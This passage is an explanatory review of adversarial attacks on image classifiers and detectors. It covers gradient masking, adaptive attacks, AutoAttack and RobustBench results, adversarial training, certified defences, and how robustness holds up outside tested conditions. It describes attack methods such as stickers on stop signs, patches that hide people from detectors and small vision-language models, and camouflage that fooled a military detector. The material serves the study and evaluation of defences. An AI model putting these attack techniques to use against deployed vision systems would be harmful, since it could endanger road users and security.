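One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures, and reported 80 per cent robust accuracy with pixel changes limited to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the model's answer, but computed the gradient as if the steps were a smooth ramp. Their attack reduced robust accuracy to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone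 reached 47 per cent, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to fool.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Under the strongest attack its inventors tried, the classifier still labelled 32.8 per cent of the pictures correctly. They said that an attack covering many more of the possible resizings and paddings would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random versions of the picture, much as RP2 averages over photographs of a sign, and reduced robust accuracy to zero.

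They also list signs that a test has run into masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit on the perturbation does not raise the attack success rate.
- An attack with no limit at all still fails on some pictures. This should be impossible, since the attacker could replace the whole picture.

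### Attacks made for the defence

These results led researchers to expect defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after learning exactly how the defence works. Almost no papers on defences included such tests in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, even though almost all had been tested against adaptive attacks. Those tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

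*Keep It Real* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on defences that compress a picture and rebuild it before classification. One defence showed classic gradient masking, but those that rebuilt the most realistic pictures kept most of their accuracy. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, attacks sometimes worked better with an approximate gradient than with the true one, so those defences may also mask gradients to some extent.

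Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This is awkward for anyone who wants to compare a hundred models, because a skilled person would have to study each one. Croce and Hein offered a partial solution called AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the usual loss.
2. The same method with a loss based on ratios between the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves these ratios unchanged, so that kind of masking fails.
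3. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
4. A black-box attack that changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradient.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a picture counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. On 49 models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model classified 89.48 per cent of pictures correctly under the first attack and none under the second. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the test researchers widely consider most reliable.

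Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, call it a minimum test, and one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke shows why. In each layer, this defence keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, which makes the gradient change abruptly. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 per cent, and running two of AutoAttack's components for longer reduced it to 7.4 per cent. An adaptive attack on a different model with the same defence reduced that model's robust accuracy to 0.16 per cent.

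### The best results in 2026

RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its ranking and adds the results of stronger attacks where somebody has found one. It excludes models with zero gradients, models that make random choices and models that solve an optimisation problem for each picture, because no standard test handles them reliably. These are its best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models by lowest known robust accuracy, beside undefended ones:

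| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 record has risen considerably from the figure of about 44 per cent for the 2018 model of Madry and colleagues. But an attacker who may change each colour value by about 3 per cent can still fool the best model on more than a quarter of the pictures, which are tiny and fall into only ten classes. On ImageNet, the attacker succeeds more often even though the permitted change is half as large.

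The exact order of the top models means little. The best ImageNet model leads the next by 0.12 points, which is six pictures in a test of 5,000. The order also depends on the attack. MeanSparse scores 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but only 73.10 per cent under an attack adapted to it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so names MeanSparse the most robust on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Bunzel also points out that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. Either progress on this test has slowed, or fewer people are submitting models.

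### Adversarial training

Nearly all the leading models use adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small after the worst permitted perturbation:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's part, and the minimum outside is the developer's. In practice, training alternates between them:

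1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Run PGD on each picture against the model as it currently stands.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, using their correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

If PGD takes ten steps, each adjustment to the model's weights needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum, so the attack used in training must be strong. A model trained against a weak attack learns to resist that attack and little else, as the model with thermometer encoding did.

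Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. According to Athalye and colleagues, training with a limit on how much each pixel can change gives little protection against perturbations measured in other ways. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds that the method scales poorly to large models. A model trained with a per-pixel limit of 8/255 may therefore gain little protection against stickers.

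### The cost in clean accuracy

The table above understates how much accuracy is lost in making a model robust, because its undefended models are older and smaller designs. Compared with those, the best robust model is only 1.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and is more accurate on ImageNet. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with stronger standard models. The best standard CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5 per cent right, so the best robust one makes nearly 13 times as many errors on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet the best standard model reaches 91 per cent.

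Those comparisons may overstate how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best standard models differ in more than their lack of it. Bunzel also compared each robust model with a standard model of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. About half the pairs across all the tests matched only approximately, but every ImageNet pair matched exactly. The averages also include models from as early as 2018, and the loss has shrunk since then.

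The loss may occur partly because a model that learns to ignore the brittle patterns Ilyas and colleagues found also loses real evidence about the correct label.

Whether robustness justifies the loss of accuracy on unattacked pictures depends on how often attacks happen. If more than about 1.5 per cent of pictures come from a white-box attacker who keeps to the 8/255 limit, the best robust CIFAR-10 model gets more pictures right overall than the undefended model in the table. The threshold rises to about 7 per cent if the comparison is with the 99.5 per cent model and attacks always fool that model. These calculations treat all errors as equally bad. If an attacker can time errors to do the most harm, robustness may be worth having at much lower attack rates.

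### Certificates and randomized smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the model's answer to a particular picture, so it also covers future attacks within that limit. The share of pictures that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the model's accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound.

One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, and an accuracy of 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies in the narrow range between the two. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73 per cent. Certificates have done better on handwritten digits, where the model that best withstood AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests had a proven robust accuracy of 93.32 per cent.

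Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer cannot change within a radius of

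R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

R is the length of the perturbation, measured like a distance in ordinary space, and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, R is about 0.58.

The proof works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps the original. In this example, a shift of 0.25 can lower the leading class's share from 99 per cent to 91 at worst, and a shift of 0.5 can lower it to 63. At 0.58 the share could fall to 50 per cent, so the certificate extends no further. With two classes, the formula gives the same distance that Ford and colleagues used to estimate how close the nearest error lies. Their estimate assumed a flat decision boundary, which is the worst case for the vote over noisy copies, so the distance is guaranteed for that vote whatever the boundary's shape.

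The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the vote and not the underlying network, which may be as easy to fool as before.
- It shows that the answer is stable, not that it is right.
- The defender has to estimate p_A from a sample, so there is a small chance, often set at 0.1 per cent, that the certificate is wrong. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ at that level of confidence.
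- More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify.

The radius is also small compared with the perturbations used in attacks in this field. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 makes a perturbation of length 1.74, three times the radius in the example. A sticker that covers 20 pixels and changes each of their colour values by 0.5 makes a perturbation of length 3.9.

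### Certificates against patches

For stickers, a more useful certificate covers any change confined to a small patch. Levine and Feizi described a method for this in 2020. The model classifies a picture many times, each time using only a narrow vertical band of it, and the most common label becomes the result. A patch can affect only the labels from bands it touches.

Suppose the picture is 32 pixels wide and each band is 4 pixels wide. There are 32 bands, one starting at each column, and those that reach the edge wrap round. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. At worst, the attacker moves all 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, cutting the lead by 16. If "stop" has 25 votes and "yield" has 5, the result after the attack is still at least 17 to 13, so the answer is certified. The proof does not depend on what the patch shows or where the attacker puts it.

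The certificate depends on the size and number of patches. Two patches of this size, set far enough apart, can touch 16 bands and change the lead by 32. No certificate is possible in that case, because a certificate for "stop" would require a lead of more than 32 from only 32 votes. The stop-sign attack used several stickers. On a 30-inch sign that fills the picture, a patch 5 pixels wide is less than 5 inches (13 centimetres) across. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, since a narrow band often shows too little of the sign to identify it.

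## Are models easier to fool outside their tested scope?

A certificate against patches 5 pixels wide gives no guarantee against a patch 6 pixels wide, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not measure robustness on road signs. Yet anyone who uses a model will eventually give it inputs unlike those in the tests. Models usually make more mistakes on such inputs even when nobody attacks them. Whether attacks also succeed more often depends on the model and on how the attacker prepares.

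### What tested scope means

A model's tested scope is everything for which somebody has test results. It has four parts:

- the task and the classes, such as the 17 kinds of US road sign on LISA-CNN's list;
- the input conditions, such as light, distance, angle and camera, or the wording of the request if the model takes written instructions;
- the perturbations that testers tried, and their sizes;
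- the surrounding system, such as the detector that finds a sign and the memory that stores it.

An input is outside the tested scope if it differs from the test inputs in any of these ways by enough to matter. No two photographs are identical, so deciding how much difference is enough requires judgement.

A model's tested scope includes the tests it failed. Before the sticker experiment, nobody had results for LISA-CNN on signs with computed stickers. Stickers of that design still fool the model, but they are now inside its tested scope.

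Tested scope differs from training data, since a developer may train a model on pictures of snow and never test it in snow. It also differs from intended use, which is what the developer says the model is for, whether or not anyone has tested it for that use.

Carmakers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which they have designed an automated driving system to work, usually including types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. The term describes the design of a whole vehicle, whereas tested scope is a record of results. A stop sign with stickers on a sunny street can be inside a car's operational design domain but outside its classifier's tested scope, because only the stickers are out of the ordinary.

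### Overturned buses and a cardboard box

The stop sign was a familiar object in ordinary light, and only the stickers on it were new. LISA-CNN's 91 per cent accuracy was measured on unaltered pictures, so it did not show how well the model would classify a sign with stickers.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, changed the input conditions instead. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, against a plain background. Inception-v3, the classifier from the microwave test, labelled 83.23 per cent of the pictures correctly when the objects were in common views. When the researchers turned and moved each object at random, the classifier was right in only 3.09 per cent of the pictures for the median object. A turn of about 8 to 10 degrees from a pose it recognised could be enough to cause an error.

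The 3.09 per cent partly reflects distance. Many of the random positions were far from the camera, where the object looks small, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. Still, the researchers found real photographs on the internet, such as ones of overturned vehicles, that the classifier also got wrong.

Nobody chose the random poses to cause an error, so these failures are not attacks. But an attacker could search for a pose that causes one, and the researchers also ran such searches. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, therefore places the work on the boundary between adversarial robustness and performance on unfamiliar data. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.4 per cent also fooled another classifier, ResNet-50, but a random pose would probably have fooled ResNet-50 nearly as often. The 75.5 per cent that also fooled the detector YOLOv3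 are more informative about transfer, because YOLOv3 was trained on different pictures.

The best-known case involving a deliberate attacker comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it with quotations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day they tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

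The Marines evaded the detector just by moving in ways it had no examples of, and needed no gradients, surrogate model or printer. A human guard might not have seen a person in the cardboard box either, but would have noticed a box moving towards the sensor.

The story is based on the recollection of Phil Root, a DARPA official, and includes no error rates. Accounts differ slightly, and WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023. The story is good evidence that people can find gaps quickly, but not of how common those gaps are in current systems.

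### Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

Such cases suggest a general argument:

1. Ordinary accuracy falls outside the tested scope.
2. Inputs there lie nearer to a decision boundary, so a smaller perturbation is enough.
3. Defences and certificates hold only for what somebody has tested.
4. The attacker chooses the conditions and can choose untested ones.

The claim about ordinary accuracy has the most support. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on several kinds of picture and tested them on another kind. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, an ordinary classifier's average accuracy fell from 94.7 per cent on the kinds it had trained on to 80.2 per cent on the new kind. On TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it fell from 86.7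 per cent at the training locations to 44.1 per cent at new ones.

But the drop in accuracy can be small. A classifier that looked for tumours in tissue images from four hospitals was right 97.5 per cent of the time on images from those hospitals and 93.6 per cent of the time on images from a fifth. Untested conditions can even be easier. A classifier tested only in fog will probably do better on a clear day.

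Odd poses do not make every model fail either. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had people and models choose between two labels for each picture. Five leading image classifiers were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best of them scored 70.1 per cent on rotated ones, where guessing would score 50. People with unlimited time scored 98.9 per cent. Most of the vision-language models also did much worse on rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 per cent.

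The researchers had chosen nearly half the rotated pictures because those pictures had fooled another network, which made the test hard for the classifiers. The best classifier scored 82 per cent on the other rotated pictures. Even so, the result for Gemini shows that the next generation of models may not share a weakness of the last. A user cannot conclude that a model will fail on overturned buses just because nobody has tested it on them.

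### Distance to the decision boundary

If unfamiliar inputs lie closer to a boundary, an attacker needs a smaller change to push them across. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured such distances in order to flag unfamiliar inputs. They worked with a network's features, the list of numbers that its last layer receives. That layer is linear, so the distance to the boundary with another class is easy to estimate:

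distance = (score of the chosen class − score of the other class) / ‖difference between the two classes' weights‖

If the scores differ by 2 and the difference between the weights has length 4, the distance is 0.5. Liu and Qin averaged this distance over all the other classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the features of CIFAR-10 pictures tended to lie further from the boundaries than those of house-number photographs.

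*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) reports a similar test on a small network trained to read handwritten digits. The average distance was 5.86 for digits and 4.77 for pictures of clothing. The two groups overlapped a good deal, with distances ranging from 2.69 to 7.49 for digits and from 1.99 to 6.66 for clothing.

These results do not show that the clothing is easier to attack. The distances are between features, but an attacker changes pixels, and a small change in pixels may produce a large change in features. The unfamiliar pictures also belonged to none of the network's classes. A digit classifier has no right answer for a picture of trousers, so an attacker cannot change its answer from right to wrong. The tests did not cover unfamiliar pictures that have a right answer, such as a stop sign in heavy fog.

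Very unfamiliar inputs can lie far from any decision boundary. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data. An input that keeps moving in a straight line eventually stays on one of the network's linear pieces, where the gap between the top two scores normally grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the top class a probability of 0.88. Five times as far out, the gap is about 10 and the probability is 0.99995. A small perturbation will not change the answer there, though the answer may be nonsense. The result applies less directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far out an image can move.

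There is better support in the special case of random noise. Ford and colleagues used a known theorem to show that, for any classifier, a higher error rate in noise lowers the limit on how far a typical noisy picture can be from an error. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy pictures wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 0.1 and the error rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent, this limit shrinks from 0.23 to 0.13. For the five networks they tested, the measured distances were close to the limit.

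So in noise, lower accuracy brings the errors closer, but the theorem does not extend to fog or to buses on their sides. The theorem also counts pictures that the classifier already gets wrong, which an attacker does not need to change.

### Do defences carry over?

Adversarial training gives only narrow protection, and it can also make a model less accurate in some ordinary conditions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training against small pixel changes can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, especially in fog and at low contrast. Ford and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training helped overall on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

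Both results may be right, since the effect seems to depend on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied classifiers that can take a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them, which fails when the bird is on land. In their mathematical model, adding perturbations to the training data, with a limit on the change to each pixel, reduced reliance on the shortcut if the shortcut was only moderately reliable or the real feature was easy to learn. In other cases, it increased that reliance. They tested this on artificial data, not photographs.

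A defender who uses randomized smoothing computes a certificate for each picture as it arrives, so the guarantee is just as valid for an unfamiliar picture as for a familiar one. However, the number of pictures that can be certified and the size of the certified radius may change. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the average certified radius against pixel changes fell by only about 6 per cent on the kind of PACS picture missing from training. The loss was about four times as large on images from the unseen hospital.

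Some certificates cover a change in the conditions themselves. In the method that Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) describe in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, the defender randomly alters the colour balance of every picture, say, before classifying it. Let σ be the standard deviation of that random change, and let ε be the average size of a later change in colour balance across all the pictures in use. Then

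loss of accuracy ≤ 2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a fifth of σ, accuracy can fall by at most 8 percentage points, and if ε equals σ, by at most 38. The proof works because the random changes before and after the shift overlap, as the clouds of noisy copies do in ordinary smoothing. It covers natural changes as well as attacks.

This is a real exception to the claim that guarantees hold only within the tested scope, but a limited one, because the defender has to pick the type of change in advance and describe it with a few numbers. Kumar and colleagues did this for colour, hue, brightness and saturation. A certificate for brightness does not cover a change in how a person moves, such as a Marine somersaulting.

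### The attacker's choice of conditions

An attacker can wait for dusk or pick a sign on a bend, but conditions that are hard for the model may also be hard for the attack. When Ma and colleagues filmed their fake stop signs outdoors, the attack succeeded 85.4 per cent of the time in sun, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. Their fake speed-limit signs, however, worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time in all three conditions. The camera's angle also made little difference to how well the edge bands that Ji and colleagues printed worked.

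An attack therefore has its own tested scope. Someone who computes stickers from daytime photographs does not know how well they will work at night, and may have to recompute them from new photographs.

An attacker who can choose the conditions still has an advantage, because they can pick whichever works best, and adding untested conditions to the options can never make the best one worse. With Ma and colleagues' stop signs, the attacker would wait for a sunny day. Test results from a few conditions may therefore understate what a patient attacker can achieve. Only experiments can settle whether attacks work better on average in untested conditions.

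### More failures and more successful attacks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest such experiment in *OODRobustBench*. They tested 706 models, most trained to resist attacks, under 23 changes to the data and six changes to the attack. The data changes included new collections of photographs, drawings of the same objects, and 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, blur and noise. For the data changes, they computed a new attack on each changed picture, with the same limit as before.

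On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points under the data changes. Fog cost 30 points and low contrast 32. Robust accuracy counts ordinary mistakes and successful attacks together, but the published figures for the top-ranked model make it possible to separate them:

| Out of 1,000 pictures | Original test pictures | Changed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 68 | 240 |
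| Wrong only because of the attack | 225 | 316 |
| Still right under attack | 707 | 444 |
| Attack success rate | 24% | 42% |

Total errors rise from 293 to 556. About two thirds of the increase comes from mistakes the model makes without an attack, and the rest comes from a higher attack success rate. If that rate had stayed at 24 per cent, the attack would have caused about 183 errors, fewer than before, because there were fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

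The best evidence that models are easier to fool outside their tested scope is that the attack success rate rises by 13 to 19 points for all 20 models in the paper's main comparison. These models had adversarial training, and the attacker had full access to them and prepared a new perturbation for each picture.

Individual models can lose far more robust accuracy than the average. One well-known defence lost 46 points when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the pictures, while the average loss was 9.

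The six changed attacks included larger pixel changes, shifts in colour and slight bending of the picture. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell by 18 points on average, and for the top-ranked model it roughly halved, from 70.7 to 35.8 per cent. Some of this drop is unsurprising because one of the new attacks only raised the limit on pixel changes from 8/255 to 12/255. The bending and colour attacks are a fairer test because they alter the picture in a different way, not just by a larger amount.

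### Sketches, wildlife and a fifth hospital

Alhamoud and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, that robustness carries over to new kinds of picture. They gave classifiers a mild form of adversarial training and attacked them with AutoAttack at a limit of 2/255. Their results also allow a calculation of attack success:

| Collection | Accuracy, familiar pictures | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Attack success, familiar | Attack success, unfamiliar |
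|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8% | 75.3% | 18% | 25% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0% | 52.2% | 27% | 35% |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 79.7% | 69.2% | 26% | 32% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife) | 71.6% | 27.5% | 26% | 86% |
| Tissue images from hospitals | 95.3% | 91.4% | 13% | 33% |

Attacks succeeded more often on unfamiliar pictures in every collection, which is consistent with OODRobustBench. But for PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, the success rate rose by only six to eight points, so most of the protection remained. In the unseen hospital, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 61 per cent, so a hospital would be much better off with the defence even if nobody had tested it on that hospital's images.

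The size of the drop is hard to predict. At the fifth hospital, ordinary accuracy fell by only four points while attack success more than doubled, so anyone checking only accuracy would have seen little cause for concern.

Measuring how different the new pictures look doesn't help much either. Alhamoud and colleagues compared the four kinds of picture in PACS using a standard measure of visual similarity. Photographs were the least similar to the other three kinds, yet certified robustness carried over to them best. For sideways shifts, the average certified radius was slightly larger on photographs than on the kinds the model had trained on. This may be because the networks had already learned from photographs. Those in the study's other experiments started from weights trained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs, and these may have too.

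### Patches on street images

The most recent comparison gives a mixed result. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested eleven models that find people in pictures. Six were object detectors and five were small vision-language models that return a box when asked to locate a person. For each model, they computed a square patch to cover the middle of a person's body and hide that person from the model. They then tested each patch on new pictures of the kinds used to make it, and on 999 street images from Waymo vehicles.

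A patch also covers part of the person, which alone may make the model miss them. The researchers therefore counted only pictures in which the model still detected the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size.

| Model | People found on street images, no patch | Attack success, familiar pictures | Attack success, street images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.3% | 20.1% | 39.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 65.8% | 61.9% | 80.4% |
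| YOLO11s | 74.5% | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| YOLO-World | 75.2% | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 51.1% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| GDINO-Tiny | 89.8% | 63.6% | 62.1% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 87.8% | 14.3% | 5.8% |
| GDINO-Base | 90.7% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| InternVL3-2B | 27.6% | 57.7% | 35.4% |
| YOLO26s | 75.5% | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 86.7% | 55.2% | 15.4% |

Attack success rose for five models and fell for six, though it hardly changed for MiniCPM and GDINO-Tiny. When no patch was present, all eleven models found a smaller share of the people in the street images than in the familiar ones, where the lowest share for any collection was 83 per cent.

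The falls in success rate are weaker evidence than they appear because the researchers did not compute new patches for the street images, which put the patches outside their own tested scope. PaliGemma 2 may be harder to fool on a street, or its patch may suit other pictures better. An attacker planning to work on a street would make a patch from street images, which would probably succeed more often. The rises in success rate do not have this problem, since RT-DETRv2 was easier to fool on street images even with a patch made for something else.

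The attack success rate can also fall while the model fails more often. With the plain grey patch, InternVL3 found the person in only 305 of the 999 street images. The adversarial patch hid about 108 of these people, so the model still found the person in about a fifth of all the images. On familiar pictures, the model found about 95 per cent of people without any patch. If the grey patch hid few of them, the model still found about 40 per cent under attack. The attack success rate was 22 points lower on the street images, but the model was more likely to miss someone wearing the adversarial patch.

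The type of failure also changed. InternVL3 drew no box in nearly all of its failures under attack on familiar pictures, but in most of its failures on street images it drew a box in the wrong place. Software can react to a missing box but may accept a misplaced one as a correct detection, so a safeguard built around missing boxes would catch few of the failures on street images.

Even the wording of the request can take a model outside its tested scope. When Liang and colleagues asked MiniCPM to "identify" rather than "locate" the person, and made other small changes to the wording, the attack success rate rose from 9.2 to 42.7 per cent. For LFM2.5, a new wording lowered the rate from 14.3 to 1.6 per cent. All the attacks were digital and white-box, and nobody wore a printed patch.

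### Models that are easy to fool everywhere

This may matter little for a model with no defence, because a capable attacker can also fool it inside its tested scope. Alhamoud and colleagues trained undefended PACS classifiers and attacked them with perturbations limited to only 2/255. The classifiers then misclassified 98 per cent of the familiar pictures they had originally got right, and nearly 100 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

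Good performance in new conditions does not protect a model from attack. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which ranked first in RobustBench for accuracy on corrupted pictures. It classified 83.5 per cent of the changed CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, more than the most robust models did. Under attack, it classified 1.0 per cent of the original pictures and 0.5 per cent of the changed ones correctly.

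This objection is correct for an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can edit the pixels. When almost every attack already succeeds inside the tested scope, the success rate can barely rise outside it. Warning users who face this kind of attacker that attacks get easier outside the tested scope would wrongly suggest that the model is safe inside it.

The objection is weaker for attackers with fewer advantages. Hiding attacks on four commercial car models worked in only two of 30 combinations, so the success rate could still rise a lot under other conditions. All eight Marines got past the detector without access to its parameters or any way to edit its pictures. For attackers like these, leaving the tested scope may reduce the knowledge and effort an attack takes, which a success rate at a fixed perturbation limit does not measure. A better test would compare the smallest perturbation,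 or the number of queries, needed to fool the model on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Neither OODRobustBench nor the studies by Alhamoud and Liang report that comparison for undefended models.

### Predicting untested results

A user has no results for either ordinary errors or attacks outside the tested scope, but results from inside it are sometimes a good substitute. For most of the data changes in OODRobustBench, a straight line through the models' results explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in robust accuracy on the changed pictures. Models that did well on the original pictures therefore tended to do comparatively well on the changed ones.

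Drawing that line requires testing other models under the same change first. The line may also be nearly flat. For fog on ImageNet, ten extra points of robust accuracy on clear pictures corresponded to only about one extra point in fog.

A model's tested robustness can completely fail to predict its robustness to new kinds of attack. Robustness to small pixel changes had almost no relation to robustness against slight bending of a CIFAR-10 picture. When Li and colleagues re-ranked the CIFAR-10 models using the changed data and attacks, one model rose from 70th place to third and another fell from 22nd to 57th, so a buyer choosing between them by the original ranking would have picked the worse one for those conditions.

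The lack of results also affects developers and attackers differently. A developer has to worry about every condition the model may meet, while an attacker with a copy of the model needs to find only one in which it fails. The attacker also has no reason to publish the result.

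## What test coverage can and cannot show

Test coverage is the share of a stated space that a set of tests reaches. If a developer lists ten kinds of weather and tests a sign classifier in seven of them, the tests cover 70 per cent of the list. The space may be operating conditions, the internal parts of a network, or possible attacks, and high coverage of one is a poor guide to coverage of the others. A developer could test the classifier on clean stop signs from every distance and in all weathers without testing it on a sign with stickers.

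### Combinations of operating conditions

Suppose a developer wants to test a sign classifier at six distances and five angles, in four kinds of light and four kinds of weather, on signs that are clean, faded or partly hidden. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 combinations, probably too many to photograph, especially since some are rare.

A less demanding aim is to include every pair of values at least once, such as fog with a faded sign. There are 191 such pairs, and each photograph contains ten of them. Each photograph has only one of the 30 pairs of distance and angle, so the developer needs at least 30 photographs. Thirty are enough, because a standard design covers all the pairs for five of the distances in 25 photographs, and five more, one at each angle, can cover the sixth distance.

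*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid t-way value combinations that appear in a set, where t is the number of factors considered together. "Valid" leaves out combinations that cannot occur. The coverage of the 30 photographs depends heavily on t:

| What the developer counts | Total | In the 30 photographs | Coverage |
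|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values (t = 2) | 191 | 191 | 100% |
| Triples of values (t = 3) | 818 | at most 300 | at most 37% |
| Complete combinations (t = 5) | 1,440 | 30 | 2% |

Testing pairs makes sense if most failures depend on only one or two factors. The 30 photographs will reveal a failure that occurs whenever a faded sign appears in fog, but they may miss one that occurs only when the sign is also at a sharp angle. Covering every triple would take at least 120 photographs.

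NIST recommends combinatorial methods for autonomous vehicles because these methods include rare combinations that traditional tests would probably miss. Testers can also measure combinatorial coverage to find gaps in an existing set of tests. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft covered about 94 per cent of the pairs. A set of open-source tests for TLS, which encrypts web connections, covered less than half of the pairs and almost none of the triples. By the same measure, the lab test of the stop-sign stickers covered 15 of the 35 possible pairs of distance and angle, or 43 per cent.

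A user can compare the tests with the intended use in a similar way. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed measuring the difference between two datasets by the combinations that appear in one but not the other. If a city's streets produce 180 of the 191 pairs and the tests lack 27 of those, then 15 per cent of the pairs found in the city are untested. The user needs a description of each picture to make this comparison, but not access to the model.

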